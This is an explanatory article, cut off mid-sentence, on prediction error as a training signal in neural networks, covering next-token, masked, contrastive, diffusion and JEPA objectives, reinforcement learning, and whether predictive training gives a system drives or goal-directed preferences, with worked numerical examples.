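# Prediction error as a training signal in neural networks, and the comparison with learning drives in the brain

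## Prediction error as a teaching signal and as a motive

Prediction error is the difference between what a system predicted and what then happened. Engineers use it to train artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Neuroscientists and psychologists use it to explain how animals learn, and some also use it to explain what animals seek out and avoid. Several writers have compared the two kinds of learning. The essayist Scott Alexander, for example, compares the training of a language model with the predictive learning of a brain. People and animals also have drives to learn, which lead them to explore, pry and ask questions. This raises the question of whether a network that learned from its prediction errors has a similar drive.

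A prediction error can change what a person expects and also what they do. Suppose a woman is listening to a tune she knows well, and the pianist plays a wrong note. She may conclude that the note belongs in this arrangement and expect it next time. She may want to hear the passage again, or she may leave. Her error is the same size in each case, so its size alone cannot explain what she does next.

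### Weights and loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers go in at one end, say the pitches of the last few notes, and other numbers come out at the other, say a guess at the next pitch. In between lie layers of simple units, called "neurons" by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write this as

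a_i = σ( Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i )

Here a_j is the output of unit j in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight, or strength, of the connection from unit j to unit i, b_i is the bias, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights start as random numbers, and what the network learns to compute about tunes depends on the values that training gives them.

Improving the weights requires a measure of how bad the present ones are. That measure is the loss, a single number. Donner and colleagues use the mean squared error: take the difference between the network's output and the right answer, square it, and average over the training examples. For a fixed set of examples this number depends only on the weights and biases, so a slight change in one weight moves the loss slightly up or down. Calculus gives the slope for all the weights at once, and training moves each weight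 a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. In practice, programs estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, take a step, and repeat with another batch.

A network with one weight can show the arithmetic. Its input is the last step in the melody, 2 semitones, and it predicts the next step by multiplying that input by the weight. With a weight of 1.5 it predicts 3 semitones, but the pianist plays 4. The loss, which is the squared error, is 1. Its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (3 − 4) × 2 = −4, so a larger weight would lower the loss. At a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.7, the prediction rises to 3.4, and the loss falls to 0.36. A second update lowers the loss to about 0.13. The calculation changes only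 the weight, after the pianist has already played the note, and does not choose an action.

Even for the engineer, the purpose of training a network is different from getting the lowest possible loss. Donner and colleagues warn that weights that fit the training examples perfectly tend to do worse on new data, a failure known as overfitting.

To give a network the right answers for sorting pictures of animals, people may have to label each picture. In self-supervised learning, the target is part of the data itself, such as the next note of a tune or the next word of a text. *Predictive learning*, an online text on computational neuroscience, treats this as the method's great advantage, since there is far more raw text than anyone could label. It extends the same principle to the brain, with the example of infants who cannot yet move about but learn a great deal by watching what happens next.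 This claim is about how infants learn, and doesn't explain why an infant looks at one thing rather than another.

### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning begins with a learner that acts. In each situation, or state, several actions are open to it, and its policy is the rule by which it picks one. After an action comes a reward, a number that makes the actions leading to it more likely in future if it is high and less likely if it is low. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. The value of a state is that expected sum, counted from the state onward under a given policy:

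V(s) = expected total of R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + …

Immediate reward and value can easily favour different choices. Suppose the listener gets −1 from the wrong note and 3 from the finale if she stays, and 0 if she leaves. She would leave if she considered only the immediate reward, but staying has the higher value, −1 + 3 = 2.

A learner seldom knows such values beforehand and must estimate them, which introduces another kind of error. After the wrong note, the listener expects 3 points from the rest of the performance, but the finale gives her only 1. Her reward prediction error is 1 − 3 = −2, and a learning rule that corrects a tenth of the error would lower the estimate from 3 to 2.8. Dopamine can serve as a signal of this kind in the mammalian brain, according to *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*. A sensory prediction error is the gap between the note she expected and the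 note she heard. It does not measure whether the note was good or bad, since she may enjoy a note she did not expect.

A neural network's policy is a function of its weights, so training on reward also works by updating the weights. The updates draw on different information, however. A prediction loss compares the output with a correct answer from the data, whereas a reward only scores the action the learner tried, and that action may also change what the learner encounters next. Language models usually go through both kinds of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train a base model on enormous quantities of data and then refine it in post-training. Reinforcement learning at this later stage gives positive feedback for outputs that people prefer, or for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. The report puts "rewarding" in quotation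 marks, which is appropriate because the definition of reward does not require that anyone enjoy it.

### Three uses of one error

If the square of a listener's sensory prediction error, e², is used as a loss, training changes the predictor's weights so that the next prediction is closer. The same e² can also be part of a reward. Adding it to the reward makes reinforcement learning favour actions that lead to surprise, such as playing the passage again, while subtracting it favours actions that lead away from surprise, such as going home.

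An error used only as a loss can shrink only through better prediction. A learner whose reward is −e² can also reduce its error by going where there is little to predict wrongly. The listener could study the new arrangement until she knows it, or she could sit in a silent room. If the reward is +e² and the predictor also learns, the reward shrinks as the predictions improve. Once the listener has learned the odd note, playing it again brings no surprise, and she has to look for another passage. The same error may therefore serve as both a teaching signal and a motive, but evidence that it drives learning is not enough to show that it motivates behavior.

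Rewards of this sort are intrinsic. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes intrinsic reward as independent of external resources such as food, and as coming from the learner's current model and its history with the environment. The survey gives curiosity as an example in animals.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, distinguishes self-supervised learning, which involves weight updates, from a motivation to reduce prediction error, which involves decisions and rewards. He considers it uncontroversial that self-supervised learning takes place in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, but he is much less sure that the motivation exists. People seek novelty and do not spend all day in dark rooms, where little would surprise them, which is evidence against such a motive. But people also sometimes dislike being confused, which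 is consistent with one. Byrnes thinks there may be a general motive to reduce error that other motives sometimes outweigh, or there may be no such motive, only others that sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Everyday behaviour is not enough to tell which is right, because a single choice can serve several ends.

### How to recognise a drive or a preference

A learning drive is a motive to take an action because of what it will teach. A preference about outcomes is a stable disposition to choose whatever actions bring about one state of the world rather than another. The key evidence for either is that an agent switches actions when a different action becomes the way to reach the same end.

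An experimenter could test whether the listener has a drive to learn by giving her two buttons. The left one replays the passage with the odd note, and the right one plays an equally pretty passage that she knows by heart. If she presses left, that might be habit, so the experimenter swaps the buttons and tells her. If she now presses right, she is choosing the passage rather than the side, but she might simply be fond of it. The experimenter then lets her hear it until she can predict every note. Her fondness may well survive that, but a drive to learn should lead her to something she cannot yet predict. If she instead prefers an evening without surprises and finds the door locked, she might cover her ears or ask the pianist to stop. If she only has a reflex to go to the door at every jarring sound, she would remain standing in front of it.

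Psychologists run stricter versions of this test on animals. By the classical criteria given in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure for testing each. To test the causal link, experimenters teach an animal to press a lever for food, then deliver the food whether or not it presses. If it was pressing to get food, it should now press less. To test the value, they teach it two actions that bring two different foods, let it eat its fill of one, and then let it choose between the actions again. They withhold both foods during this last test so that the animal cannot learn from what it receives. According to *Translational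 studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, goal-directed action combines knowledge of consequences with the value of the outcome. The two procedures complement each other because either part can fail on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to artificial systems, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, these probabilities swap and left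 becomes the better choice, even though the cheese is still probably on the right. A mouse that learns of the change and switches direction is pursuing the cheese, while one that keeps going right may only have a habit.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not one either, because it would not adjust if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise excludes thermostats and objects that achieve outcomes by accident from what it calls functional agency. But a designer who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designer does adapt. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same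 way: the training process is an agent, but the trained policy in general is not, because its weights no longer change.

If a training process is given different text, it will arrive at different weights that predict the new text. The process is therefore directed at low loss in a fairly clear sense, but it does not follow that the finished network would do anything to keep its loss low. A finished network may still respond to a change in its input, much as the listener responded when the experimenter told her about the buttons, so a language model can be tested with its weights fixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) runs such a test on a grid. In one version, the agent must fetch a key to open a door that blocks the way to its goal. In another, two equally good paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them.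 An agent with no end but the goal would have no reason to favour the path with the key.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness, which tests of this kind rely on, are too permissive unless properly qualified. If an agent cannot influence an outcome, every policy serves that outcome equally well, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. The paper also distinguishes between being directed toward a goal and being able to reach it. Both points are reasons to design the test carefully more than reasons to abandon it. The system must be able to affect the outcome and understand the changed situation, and at least one rival goal must predict a different choice. Otherwise neither success nor failure is much evidence about the system's preferences.

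### The question and the evidence

No single method can fully determine whether learning from prediction error gives a system only a better predictor, or also a drive to learn or preferences about outcomes. Mathematics can establish whether lowering a prediction loss amounts to maximising a reward, and under what assumptions, but not which dispositions a particular network will end up with. Recordings from animal brains can show that cells respond to errors, but it takes interventions on those cells to show whether the signals cause learning or alter choices. Brain imaging can measure how closely activity in people resembles the internal activity of a predictive model, though two systems with similar representations may still differ in what moves them to act.

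Evidence about motives has to come from choices. Experiments can test whether people and animals will work for information, or give something up for it, when it brings them no other benefit. With artificial learners, researchers can reward or penalise surprise directly and observe the resulting behaviour. This shows what such a reward does, but not whether ordinary predictive training supplies one. Preference tests on language models can check whether a model still chooses the same outcome when the means of reaching it change. If a model passes, its preference might still come from the text it learned to predict, from post-training or from its current instructions. To separate these sources, researchers would have to compare the base model with its post-trained successor under the same instructions.

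## How the training objectives for text, audio and images work

A base model acquires nearly all its abilities by learning to predict how a text continues. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. Networks for speech, images and video train on related tasks, which differ in what the network predicts and how the training program measures its error. Both affect what the network has to learn.

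### Predicting the next token

The training program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At each position, the network reads the tokens so far and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, including the absurd ones. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

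p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The loss at that position is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next in the text, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. For a whole text of T tokens, Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, adds these up:

L = − Σ_t ln p_t(x_(t+1))

The sum runs over the T − 1 positions that have a token after them, and x_(t+1) is the token after position t. This loss is usually called cross-entropy, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 for the true token gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats.

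Improving the prediction requires the slope of the loss with respect to each score. For softmax with cross-entropy, this slope is the predicted probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that this has much the same form as the error in ordinary regression, which is an estimate minus an observation, but here the prediction error has one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

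Suppose the text reads "The pianist played the wrong note", and the vocabulary has only four words. The network has read everything up to "wrong" and gives "note" a probability of 0.25. One step of gradient descent on the scores, with a learning rate of 1, has these effects:

| Candidate | Probability before | Slope | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| note | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0.50 |
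| chord | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.29 |
| tune | 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| key | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 1.39 nats to 0.69. The probability of "chord" falls the most because the network had given it the highest probability. All four probabilities would have changed even if the step had changed only the score of "note", because they must add up to 1. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the derivative of softmax, which shows that raising that one score by a small amount d lowers the probability of each other word by about d times that word's probability times the probability of "note". With d at 0.1, the probability of "chord" would fall by about 0.0125 and that of "key" by about 0.0025.

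In a real network, the program can change the scores only through the weights, which every other sentence also uses. It works the slopes back through the layers and changes each weight very slightly. A step that makes "note" more likely here may also make it more likely after "The singer missed a high". The updates depend only on the slopes. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) points out that the value of the loss itself has no effect on training, so adding 100 to every loss would leave every update the same. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the loss as a reward for the correct token, which does not change the updates either.

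Cross-entropy does not depend on how similar the wrong tokens are to the correct one. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes it as independent of the underlying geometry of the tokens. If the network had assigned its 0.50 probability to "banana" instead of "chord", the loss would still have been 1.39 nats. Trained networks nevertheless treat "chord" and "note" as more alike than "banana" and "note", which they can only have learned from the contexts in which the words occur.

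Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, explains how this can happen. His model scores a word by multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the word and one for the context. For the loss to be low, the context's list has to capture which words could come next and how likely each is. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Wang tested this in a simulation with 16 groups of words, without showing the network the grouping. The distances it learned between the groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. His proofs mostly assume unlimited data, and the simulation is tiny, but the principle is general. To lower the loss on chess records or court transcripts, a network has to represent whatever in them changes the odds of the next token.

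Even a perfect predictor would keep making errors. Suppose that "note" follows this sentence opening in 60% of all texts and "chord" in the other 40%. The best prediction is then 0.6 and 0.4, with an average loss of 0.67 nats. The slope for the score of "note" is −0.4 when "note" occurs and +0.6 when "chord" occurs. These slopes average to zero, 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the network has nothing further to learn here, even though its loss is above zero every time. Teoh likewise separates the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones, which shrinks with training and scale, from the noise of seeing a single token at a time, which training cannot remove.

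### Filling in hidden words

A network can also learn by filling gaps. BERT, an influential text network from 2018, was typically trained with 15% of the tokens masked, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). The loss is again cross-entropy, but the network can use the words on both sides of a gap. In "The pianist played the wrong ___ and broke two strings", the end of the sentence makes "note" less likely and "chord" more likely. Wang's analysis applies whether the context lies on one side of the target token or on both, because it requires only a target token and some context.

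Context from both sides helps a network understand a finished text, but a network that writes from left to right has only the left side. Masking also yields fewer predictions per text. *A Brief Overview of Unsupervised Neural Speech Representation Learning* (2022) makes this point about speech, where only the masked part of a recording is hard to reconstruct. Some recent systems, called masked diffusion models, write by starting from a row of masks and replacing them with words over several rounds. For these models, *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) derives the same slope as above, predicted probability minus observed token.

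### Predicting speech

A speech recording is a long series of air-pressure measurements, with no ready-made vocabulary of sounds and no marks to show where one sound ends and the next begins. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) lists both problems among the main obstacles to using text methods on speech. Something therefore has to define the units before a network can predict sounds.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, let the network develop its own units during training. Its first layers turn the recording into a list of numbers for about every 20 milliseconds. The program hides about 49% of these time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. Meanwhile a separate module, which does see the hidden steps, replaces each with the nearest thing it has in a learned stock of sound units. The network then has to pick the true unit for a hidden step out of a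 line-up that also contains 100 distractors, all taken from other hidden steps in the same recording. Its error is again a surprisal:

loss = − ln [ e^(s(c, q)/κ) / Σ e^(s(c, q′)/κ) ]

Here c is the network's output for the hidden step, q is the true unit, and q′ runs over all 101 candidates. The function s measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and κ is a constant, set to 0.1 in these experiments. A network that guessed at random would have a loss of ln 101, or 4.62 nats. Researchers call this kind of loss contrastive because it depends on telling the right answer from wrong ones. Since the distractors come from the same recording, the speaker's voice and the background noise do little to identify the true unit, so the network has to represent which sound fits between its neighbours.

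A second term in the loss encourages the network to use all the sound units equally often, since otherwise a handful of units might come to represent every sound. After training on 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, the network became a usable speech recogniser with only ten minutes of transcribed speech. With a separate language model helping to decode its output, it got 4.8% of the words wrong on clear recordings and 8.2% on harder ones.

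HuBERT fixes the units beforehand. A standard clustering program sorts short frames of sound into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the network learns to predict the group number of each hidden frame, with cross-entropy as the loss. The groups are crude and need not match the consonants and vowels of any language. In a second round, the program sorts the trained network's internal features into 500 groups, which become the targets for further training. Hsu and colleagues find that the consistency of the targets matters more than their correctness.

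They also explain why the loss should count only the hidden frames. If it covered only the visible frames, the network could do well by copying the clustering program. To predict a hidden frame, the network has to work out what the surrounding sounds are and how sounds tend to follow one another, so it learns something about both acoustics and language.

*W2v-BERT* (2021) combines the two approaches. One part of the network learns a fixed set of discrete speech tokens through a contrastive loss, and another part learns to predict the tokens at hidden positions with cross-entropy. Once a recording has been converted into a sequence of such tokens, a network can also predict the next audio token from the earlier ones, as it would the next word, and a decoder can turn its predictions back into sound. The tokens determine what such a network has to represent. If they preserve the speaker's pitch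 and hesitations, the loss depends on how well the network predicts these as well as the words.

### Hidden patches and added noise

The masked autoencoder applies gap-filling to pictures. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hide a large share of them, for example 75%, which leaves 49 of 196 patches visible. A large network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches, and a smaller one, the decoder, uses the result to fill in the missing pixels. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and real pixels in the hidden patches. Pictures need far more masking than text because neighbouring patches are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by continuing the surrounding colours. With three quarters of the picture hidden, the network has to represent what the patches have in common,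 which *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) equates with the statistical dependence among them. For instance, if a few visible patches show black and white keys, the rest of the picture probably contains more of a piano.

Squared error treats uncertainty differently from cross-entropy. Suppose a hidden pixel is black (0) in half of the pictures that fit the visible patches and white (1) in the other half. Guessing black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. The best prediction is therefore a grey that occurs in none of the pictures. A language model trained with cross-entropy can give two equally likely words a probability of 0.5 each instead of blending them.

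Diffusion models, which generate many of today's synthetic images, learn by removing noise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates the forward process, which adds noise to training data, from the reverse process, which generates new samples. In training, the program draws a random number for each pixel and mixes it with the original value:

noisy pixel = a × original pixel + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

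If an original pixel is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and in the common version it predicts the noise that the program added. If it predicts −0.3 for this pixel, its squared error is 0.04. Predicting the noise also amounts to predicting the picture, because subtracting b times the noise from the noisy pixel and dividing by a gives the original pixel. With the true noise, this is (0.08 − 0.8 × (−0.5)) / 0.6 = 0.8, and with the network's prediction it is about 0.53.

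The program varies the noise level from one example to the next. When the noise is light, the network mainly has to model edges and textures. As the noise gets heavier, it has to model which kinds of scenes are plausible. Many originals could have produced the same heavily noised picture, so the best guess is again a blurry average. The generator produces a sharp picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, so that each step narrows down what the next has to predict. During generation there is no original picture to compare with, so no error can be computed.

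### Predicting representations, and collapse

Much of a video is unpredictable and unimportant. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, which a network that predicts pixels has to predict too. Their system uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It predicts a representation of the missing part of the video, which is a list of numbers that another network computes from that part. Some models of the cerebral cortex take a similar approach.

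V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video. The program hides parts of a clip, an encoder E turns the visible remainder x into representations, and a predictor P uses these to predict the representations of the hidden parts y. A second encoder, Ē, which receives the full clip, supplies the targets. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

loss = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

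To lower the prediction error, the network has to represent what one part of a scene reveals about another, such as the path of a moving object. It can leave out the grass if the target encoder does too.

This freedom also lets the network reach zero loss without learning anything. Suppose that both encoders output (3, 3) for every clip, whether it shows a piano or a football match. The predictor then only has to output (3, 3) every time. *JEPA for RL* (2025) describes this constant output as the basic case of collapse and detects it by the variance of the representations, which drops below one ten-millionth in a collapsed network. Collapse can also be partial, as when the encoder only produces pairs like (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), so that the second number adds nothing to the first. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish this dimensional collapse from the complete kind. They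 explain that reconstruction is much less prone to either because the network must be able to recover the original input from its representations. Next-token prediction is also safe, because the text fixes the target and the network cannot make it easier.

V-JEPA 2 limits how readily the targets follow the predictions. The program computes no slopes for the target encoder Ē, so an update can reduce the error only by moving the prediction toward the target. The weights of Ē are a moving average of the weights of E, for example keeping 99% of their old value at each step and taking 1% from E. This works in practice, but the constant solution still has zero loss. Balestriero and LeCun raise this objection against many of the existing safeguards, and add that the safeguards are sensitive to their settings and poorly understood. A simpler option is to keep the target encoder's weights fixed. *Rethinking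 JEPA* (2025) does this and reports better accuracy than V-JEPA 2 for the same amount of computation.

Other methods use a loss that penalises collapse. In a contrastive loss such as that of wav2vec 2.0, a network that gave every candidate the same representation could not tell the true one from the 100 distractors, so its loss would stay at chance level. *JEPA for RL* adds a loss term that falls as the representations become more varied, up to a limit. That term would still allow the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), which vary even though the two numbers in each pair are the same. Preventing this requires a further penalty on numbers that duplicate each other. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) summarises a method named VICReg that applies both penalties.

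Balestriero and LeCun go further and specify the shape of the whole cloud of representations, which should be a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Their method measures the cloud along many random directions and penalises departures from the bell curve in each. A collapsed cloud is a single point, so it is penalised immediately. They report that this makes the moving average and the blocked slopes unnecessary. But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) finds that the representations of a network trained this way do not have the intended shape, that the penalty can be small even when the shape is quite different, and that it conflicts with the prediction term. The two sides disagree about what a good representation looks like, but both accept that the prediction error alone does not guarantee one.

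*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) shows that in text, even if a predictor of representations avoids collapse, it does best by outputting an average of the possible continuations, much like the grey pixel. After "The pianist played the wrong", it would output something between "note" and "chord" that corresponds to no word. The method has been more successful with video. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the original V-JEPA did at least as well after fine-tuning as comparable networks that had learned by reconstructing pixels.

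### What the leading models use

The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 whose developers have published their methods all start from next-token prediction. Many add multi-token prediction, in which extra output layers predict tokens further ahead and their losses are added to the main loss with a smaller weight. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that do so, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next. The extra predictions improve performance, especially in mathematics and code, and speed up text generation. Developers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini disclose much less, so the details of their objectives are less certain.

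Some models that take in both images and text can be trained to predict only the text. In the native multimodal training that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, one network reads image patches and text tokens in a single sequence, but the loss covers only the text tokens. The network therefore has to represent whatever in an image helps to predict the words around it. For example, a photograph captioned "an upright piano" trains the network to distinguish upright pianos from grand pianos, but not to predict the pattern of the carpet under the piano.

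According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek pre-trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Post-training began with separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent. Each specialist first learned from good examples in its field, then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for meeting that field's criteria for success. Finally, a single model learned to match the specialists' probabilities on text that it had written itself. Learning from examples normally uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, on better chosen text, so the switch from prediction to reward happens partway through post-training. Li and colleagues introduce reward earlier, by rewarding a model for predicting the next segment of ordinary text.

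The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the predictive training that comes before it. The developers of Composer 2, a coding model, continued the next-token training of an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on a large body of mostly code before they applied reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on a smaller model, in which the developers gave the same reinforcement learning to versions with different amounts of this extra training. They conclude that the extra training improves the results of reinforcement learning.

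### When the error exists

During training, the program has both the prediction and the true continuation, so it can compute the difference between them. When someone uses the finished model, there is usually no true continuation. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the model writes "note" where "chord" would have been correct, no program computes a loss and the weights don't change.

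A user may reply, "No, it was a chord." This sentence becomes part of the model's context and may change its next predictions a good deal, but it does not change the weights. In a new conversation without that sentence, the model would start from the same state as before. The company might store the exchange and train on it later, in which case the error would arise during training and lead to a new set of weights.

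Software can measure a prediction error without learning from it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) notes that if V-JEPA receives the opening frames of a video and predicts the rest, its training loss measures how wrong it was about the future. Researchers can record this loss while the network's weights are fixed. Language models with multi-token prediction also make a similar comparison in everyday use. To save time, the extra layers draft several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the drafts against its own next-token predictions and discards those that disagree. Discarding a draft wastes a little time but doesn't change the weights. The check compares two parts of one model, so it doesn't show whether either was right about the world.

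A deployed system can also use predictions to guide its actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder of V-JEPA 2 and used 62 hours of robot videos to train a new predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. Given a picture of the desired result, the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome comes close to it. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way. The search is designed to reduce the difference between the predicted outcome and a goal supplied by a person. The system's prediction error would instead be the difference between the predicted outcome and what the camera later showed.

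A model could in principle learn while in use, and *DeepSeek-V4* mentions such online learning as a topic for future research. A deployed model would then keep receiving errors and updating its weights, and its actions would partly determine which errors it received.

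## Formal analysis: is a prediction loss a reward?

For a single token, next-token training and reinforcement learning can make the same change to a network's weights, so in a narrow mathematical sense a prediction loss is a reward. But the reward has an unusual form, and it depends on a text that the network's guesses cannot change. When a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts, how the error is used for training matters a great deal.

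### One token as a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of a task from the first action to the last reward. The shortest episode for a language model has a single action, which is to pick one token. If the model picks token a with probability p_a and the reward for that token is r_a, the expected reward is

J = Σ_a p_a r_a

Let ∇ stand for the slope with respect to the weights. With the rewards held constant, the slope of J is Σ_a r_a ∇p_a. Since ∇ ln p = ∇p / p, this is the same as

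∇J = Σ_a p_a r_a ∇ ln p_a

This expression is the policy gradient. It is an average over the tokens the model might produce, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program samples a token from the model and then moves the weights in the direction that makes this token more likely, in proportion to the reward.

Next-token training raises the log-probability of the correct token, x, and the slope it follows is

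∇ ln p_x = (1/p_x) ∇p_x

This equals Σ_a r_a ∇p_a if the reward for the correct token x is 1/p_x, where p_x is the model's probability of that token, and the reward for every other token is 0. *Diversity or Precision?* uses this derivation to describe cross-entropy training as a policy gradient for one-token episodes.

In the earlier example, the model gave "note" a probability of 0.25. Under reinforcement learning, it would pick "note" one time in four and receive a reward of 4 each time it did. With a learning rate of 1, each success would raise the score of "note" by 4 × 0.75 = 3, and each failure would change nothing. The average increase per trial is 0.75, the same as in one step of next-token training. Next-token training needs no trials, because the training text already contains the correct token.

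The program has to treat the reward as a constant during each update, even though the reward depends on the model's own probability. If the slope included this dependence, it would be zero, because the expected reward is p_x × 1/p_x = 1 however well the model predicts. Training increases the average log-probability of the correct tokens, which is the loss with its sign changed, but leaves the expected reward at 1.

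### A reward for being right

A more obvious reward for prediction would be 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then p_x, and its gradient is p_x ∇ ln p_x. Each update is therefore p_x times the log-likelihood update, or a hundredth of it when the correct token has a probability of 0.01. The factor of 1/p_x in the cross-entropy reward cancels this scaling.

The two rewards lead to different predictors when a text can continue in more than one way. If the commoner of two tokens comes next in 70% of cases and the rarer in 30%, and the model gives the commoner one a probability of q, then

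expected log loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

expected plain reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

| Probability of the commoner token (q) | Expected log loss, in nats | Expected plain reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where the model's probabilities match the data. The plain reward rises all the way to q = 1, so the policy that maximizes it always outputs the more common token.

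The reward of 1/p explains why cross-entropy training stops at 70/30. When the model gives the more common token a probability of q = 0.9, picking that token gives an average reward of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and picking the rarer one gives 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the updates shift probability to the rarer token. At q = 0.7, both average rewards are 1 and the probabilities stop shifting.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show a similar contrast in trained networks. The task was to find the parity of a string of bits, which depends on whether the number of bits of one kind is odd or even. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others were longer and worked it out bit by bit. When a quarter of the examples were long, a network trained on next-token prediction also wrote long answers a quarter of the time. The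 long answers were correct and the short ones were guesses that were right half the time, so the network was right in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of cases. When the software always chose the most likely token, the network gave only short answers and did no better than chance.

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Long answers made up 25% of all answers but 40% of the correct ones, so rewarding correctness made them more common. Accuracy soon reached 100%, even when the model always chose the most likely token. Next-token training had taught the model to reproduce the mix of short and long answers in the data, and the reward replaced that mix with long answers, which were reliably correct.

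*Diversity or Precision?* treats cross-entropy as one setting in a family of rewards, and reports that settings that concentrate probability more sharply give a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

### Why a guess earns nothing later

An ordinary policy gradient credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. In chess, for example, giving up a piece on move 10 may get credit for a win on move 40. A one-token episode has no later rewards, but one could instead treat the whole text, with its many tokens, as the episode.

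This would add no credit for influence, because the text is fixed. At every position, the training program gives the network the true text so far, whatever the network would have guessed. If it guesses "chord" and the text has "note", the next context still ends in "note". Let C be the expected total reward from all later tokens. It is the same for every guess at the present one, so its contribution to the policy gradient is

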